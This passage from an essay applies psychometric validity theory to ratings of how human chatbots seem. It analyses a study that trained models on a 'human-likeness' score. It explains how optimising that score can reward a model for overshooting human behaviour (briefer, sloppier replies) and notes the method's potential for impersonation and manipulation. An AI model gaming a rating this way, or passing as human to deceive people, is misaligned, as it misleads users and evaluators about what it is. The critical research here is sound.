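The rule applies most clearly to the Turing test, because the machine's lead was large and many readers will take it to mean that the machine resembles a person. It hardly applies to Smallville, because the crowdworkers were writing for fictional characters.

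The gesture challenge and the Smallville study each used a second method alongside the ratings. This made the ratings much more useful because readers could see immediately what the ratings did not measure. For the Turing test, a separate analysis added a second method later.

### Training on the rating

A misleading score does more damage when developers use it to train a model. Cronbach and Meehl's discussion of coaching suggests a way to detect the problem. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as their test score, the test measures something real, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of ability. The equivalent check for a chatbot is whether training makes it behave more like people or only makes judges like it more.

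Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, trained language models to seem more human. They began with 557 games from Jones and Bergen's Turing test and had GPT-5 guess which party was the person and give reasons. They condensed its 2,735 reasons into 32 descriptions, such as "Uses lowercase texting style", and kept the 16 that were most useful. GPT-5 rated each person or machine from 1 to 5 on every description, and the score was:

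human-likeness = sum of (rating × weight) − 2.66

The researchers chose the weights that best separated the real people from the machines. The score therefore depends on who was actually human rather than on whom the judges believed, which is a clear advantage over training on win rates. The score also worked on conversations from a study of cancer care. When one human patient (an actor) and one AI patient were picked at random, the human scored higher about 91% of the time, although the AI patient used GPT-3.5, which was already old.

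A score that is good at detecting machines may still be a bad target for training. The largest positive weights were for brief, casual replies (1.37) and for typing mistakes and informal grammar (0.71). Natural, idiomatic phrasing (−0.73) and natural follow-up questions (−0.43) had negative weights. These may have helped to identify machines that had been made to sound natural, but training a chatbot on the score would reward it for phrasing things less naturally and asking fewer follow-up questions.

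The formula also keeps adding points after a model passes the human level. With these weights, the highest possible score is about 12, while the human patients averaged −1.66. A model could therefore gain points by becoming briefer and sloppier than any real patient. A safer target would reward a model for matching people's average and spread on each description, and would subtract points for going past them.

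Hasan and colleagues used the score to rank dialogues that eight language models had written for 1,800 invented patients, then trained seven models to prefer the higher-scoring dialogues. In Qwen2.5-14B, the model they examined most closely, the biggest change was towards brief, casual replies. Its ratings became less varied on at least four of the 16 descriptions and more varied on two. One would expect a reward that favours the same behaviour every time to reduce variety, though the researchers rightly call these observations inconclusive.

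Sixty-nine people then played doctors. Each chatted with two simulated patients side by side and chose the one that seemed more human. Uncertain choices received partial credit.

| Model | Win rate against the other models |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B after training | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.3% |

No real person took part as a patient, so there is no human win rate to compare these with. The results would look the same whether training had brought the model closer to people or taken it past them. The improvement was also fairly small. The published Elo ratings imply that the trained model would score about 55% against its untrained version, and the two were compared only about 108 times, too few to distinguish this reliably from an even match.

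Afterwards, 22 of 55 participants said they had looked for brevity, and 18 had looked for familiar signs of AI, such as long dashes. Hasan and colleagues note that these criteria resemble the ones in their score. This overlap helps explain why the training worked, but it also means the participants' choices aren't independent evidence of resemblance.

Comparing the length of the trained model's replies with that of human patients' replies would be easy. In the cancer study, human patients averaged about 20 words per turn and the AI patient about 25, so somewhat shorter replies would be more realistic, but an average of eight words would be too short. This matters because Hasan and colleagues mention communication training and patient simulation as uses, and a medical student who practises only with curt patients will be badly prepared for a talkative one.

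They also warn that people could use the method for impersonation and manipulation, and that nothing directly prevents this. A score above the human level would not be a flaw for those uses.

### Objections from validity theory

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject the broad idea of validity behind these checks and argue for a much simpler one. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Messick's view also includes how scores are interpreted and used, and the consequences. Under their definition, a thermometer is a valid measure of temperature even if a doctor uses the reading to justify a bad treatment.

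In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that people use "validity" for two incompatible concerns: what a score means and whether a particular use of it is defensible. This is a fair criticism of any report that calls a test "valid" without saying for what. Kane's approach can accommodate it because the decision is a separate step, so researchers can reject a use without changing their minds about what the score measures.

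The simpler definition also supports the rule for above-human scores. Greater resemblance to people could raise a machine's ratings as far as parity, but something else must be causing any points beyond that. Borsboom and colleagues would presumably also ask whether human-likeness exists as a single attribute, and it may not. A chatbot can match people's tone without matching their variety, and reporting the two separately is useful because there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other.

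Even so, the consequences of using a rating deserve attention. If developers train on a rating and their models become more uniform, that is a bad result for anyone who wanted realistic characters, and it is also evidence about what the rating measures. Training on the score can expose a problem that nobody noticed before it was used this way.

Another objection is that psychologists designed these tools for people. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute of people. Abilities that go together in people also may not go together in machines. A person who can discuss Shakespeare can nearly always count the letters in a short word, but a language model that can discuss Shakespeare may not be able to. Wallach and colleagues agree that giving human tests to AI systems unchanged would be naive. They recommend borrowing the social sciences' way of questioning a measurement rather than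 the tests.

The objection is weaker for human-likeness ratings than for most AI evaluations, because the raters are human and psychologists developed these methods to find halo effects and stereotypes. The objection is stronger when researchers calculate correlations across chatbots. Factor analysis and the multitrait-multimethod matrix work best with many independent cases, but a sample of 40 chatbots may include 15 versions of the same model that share most of their training data. Researchers can reduce the problem by treating related models as one group, though they may then have too few groups to estimate the correlations precisely.
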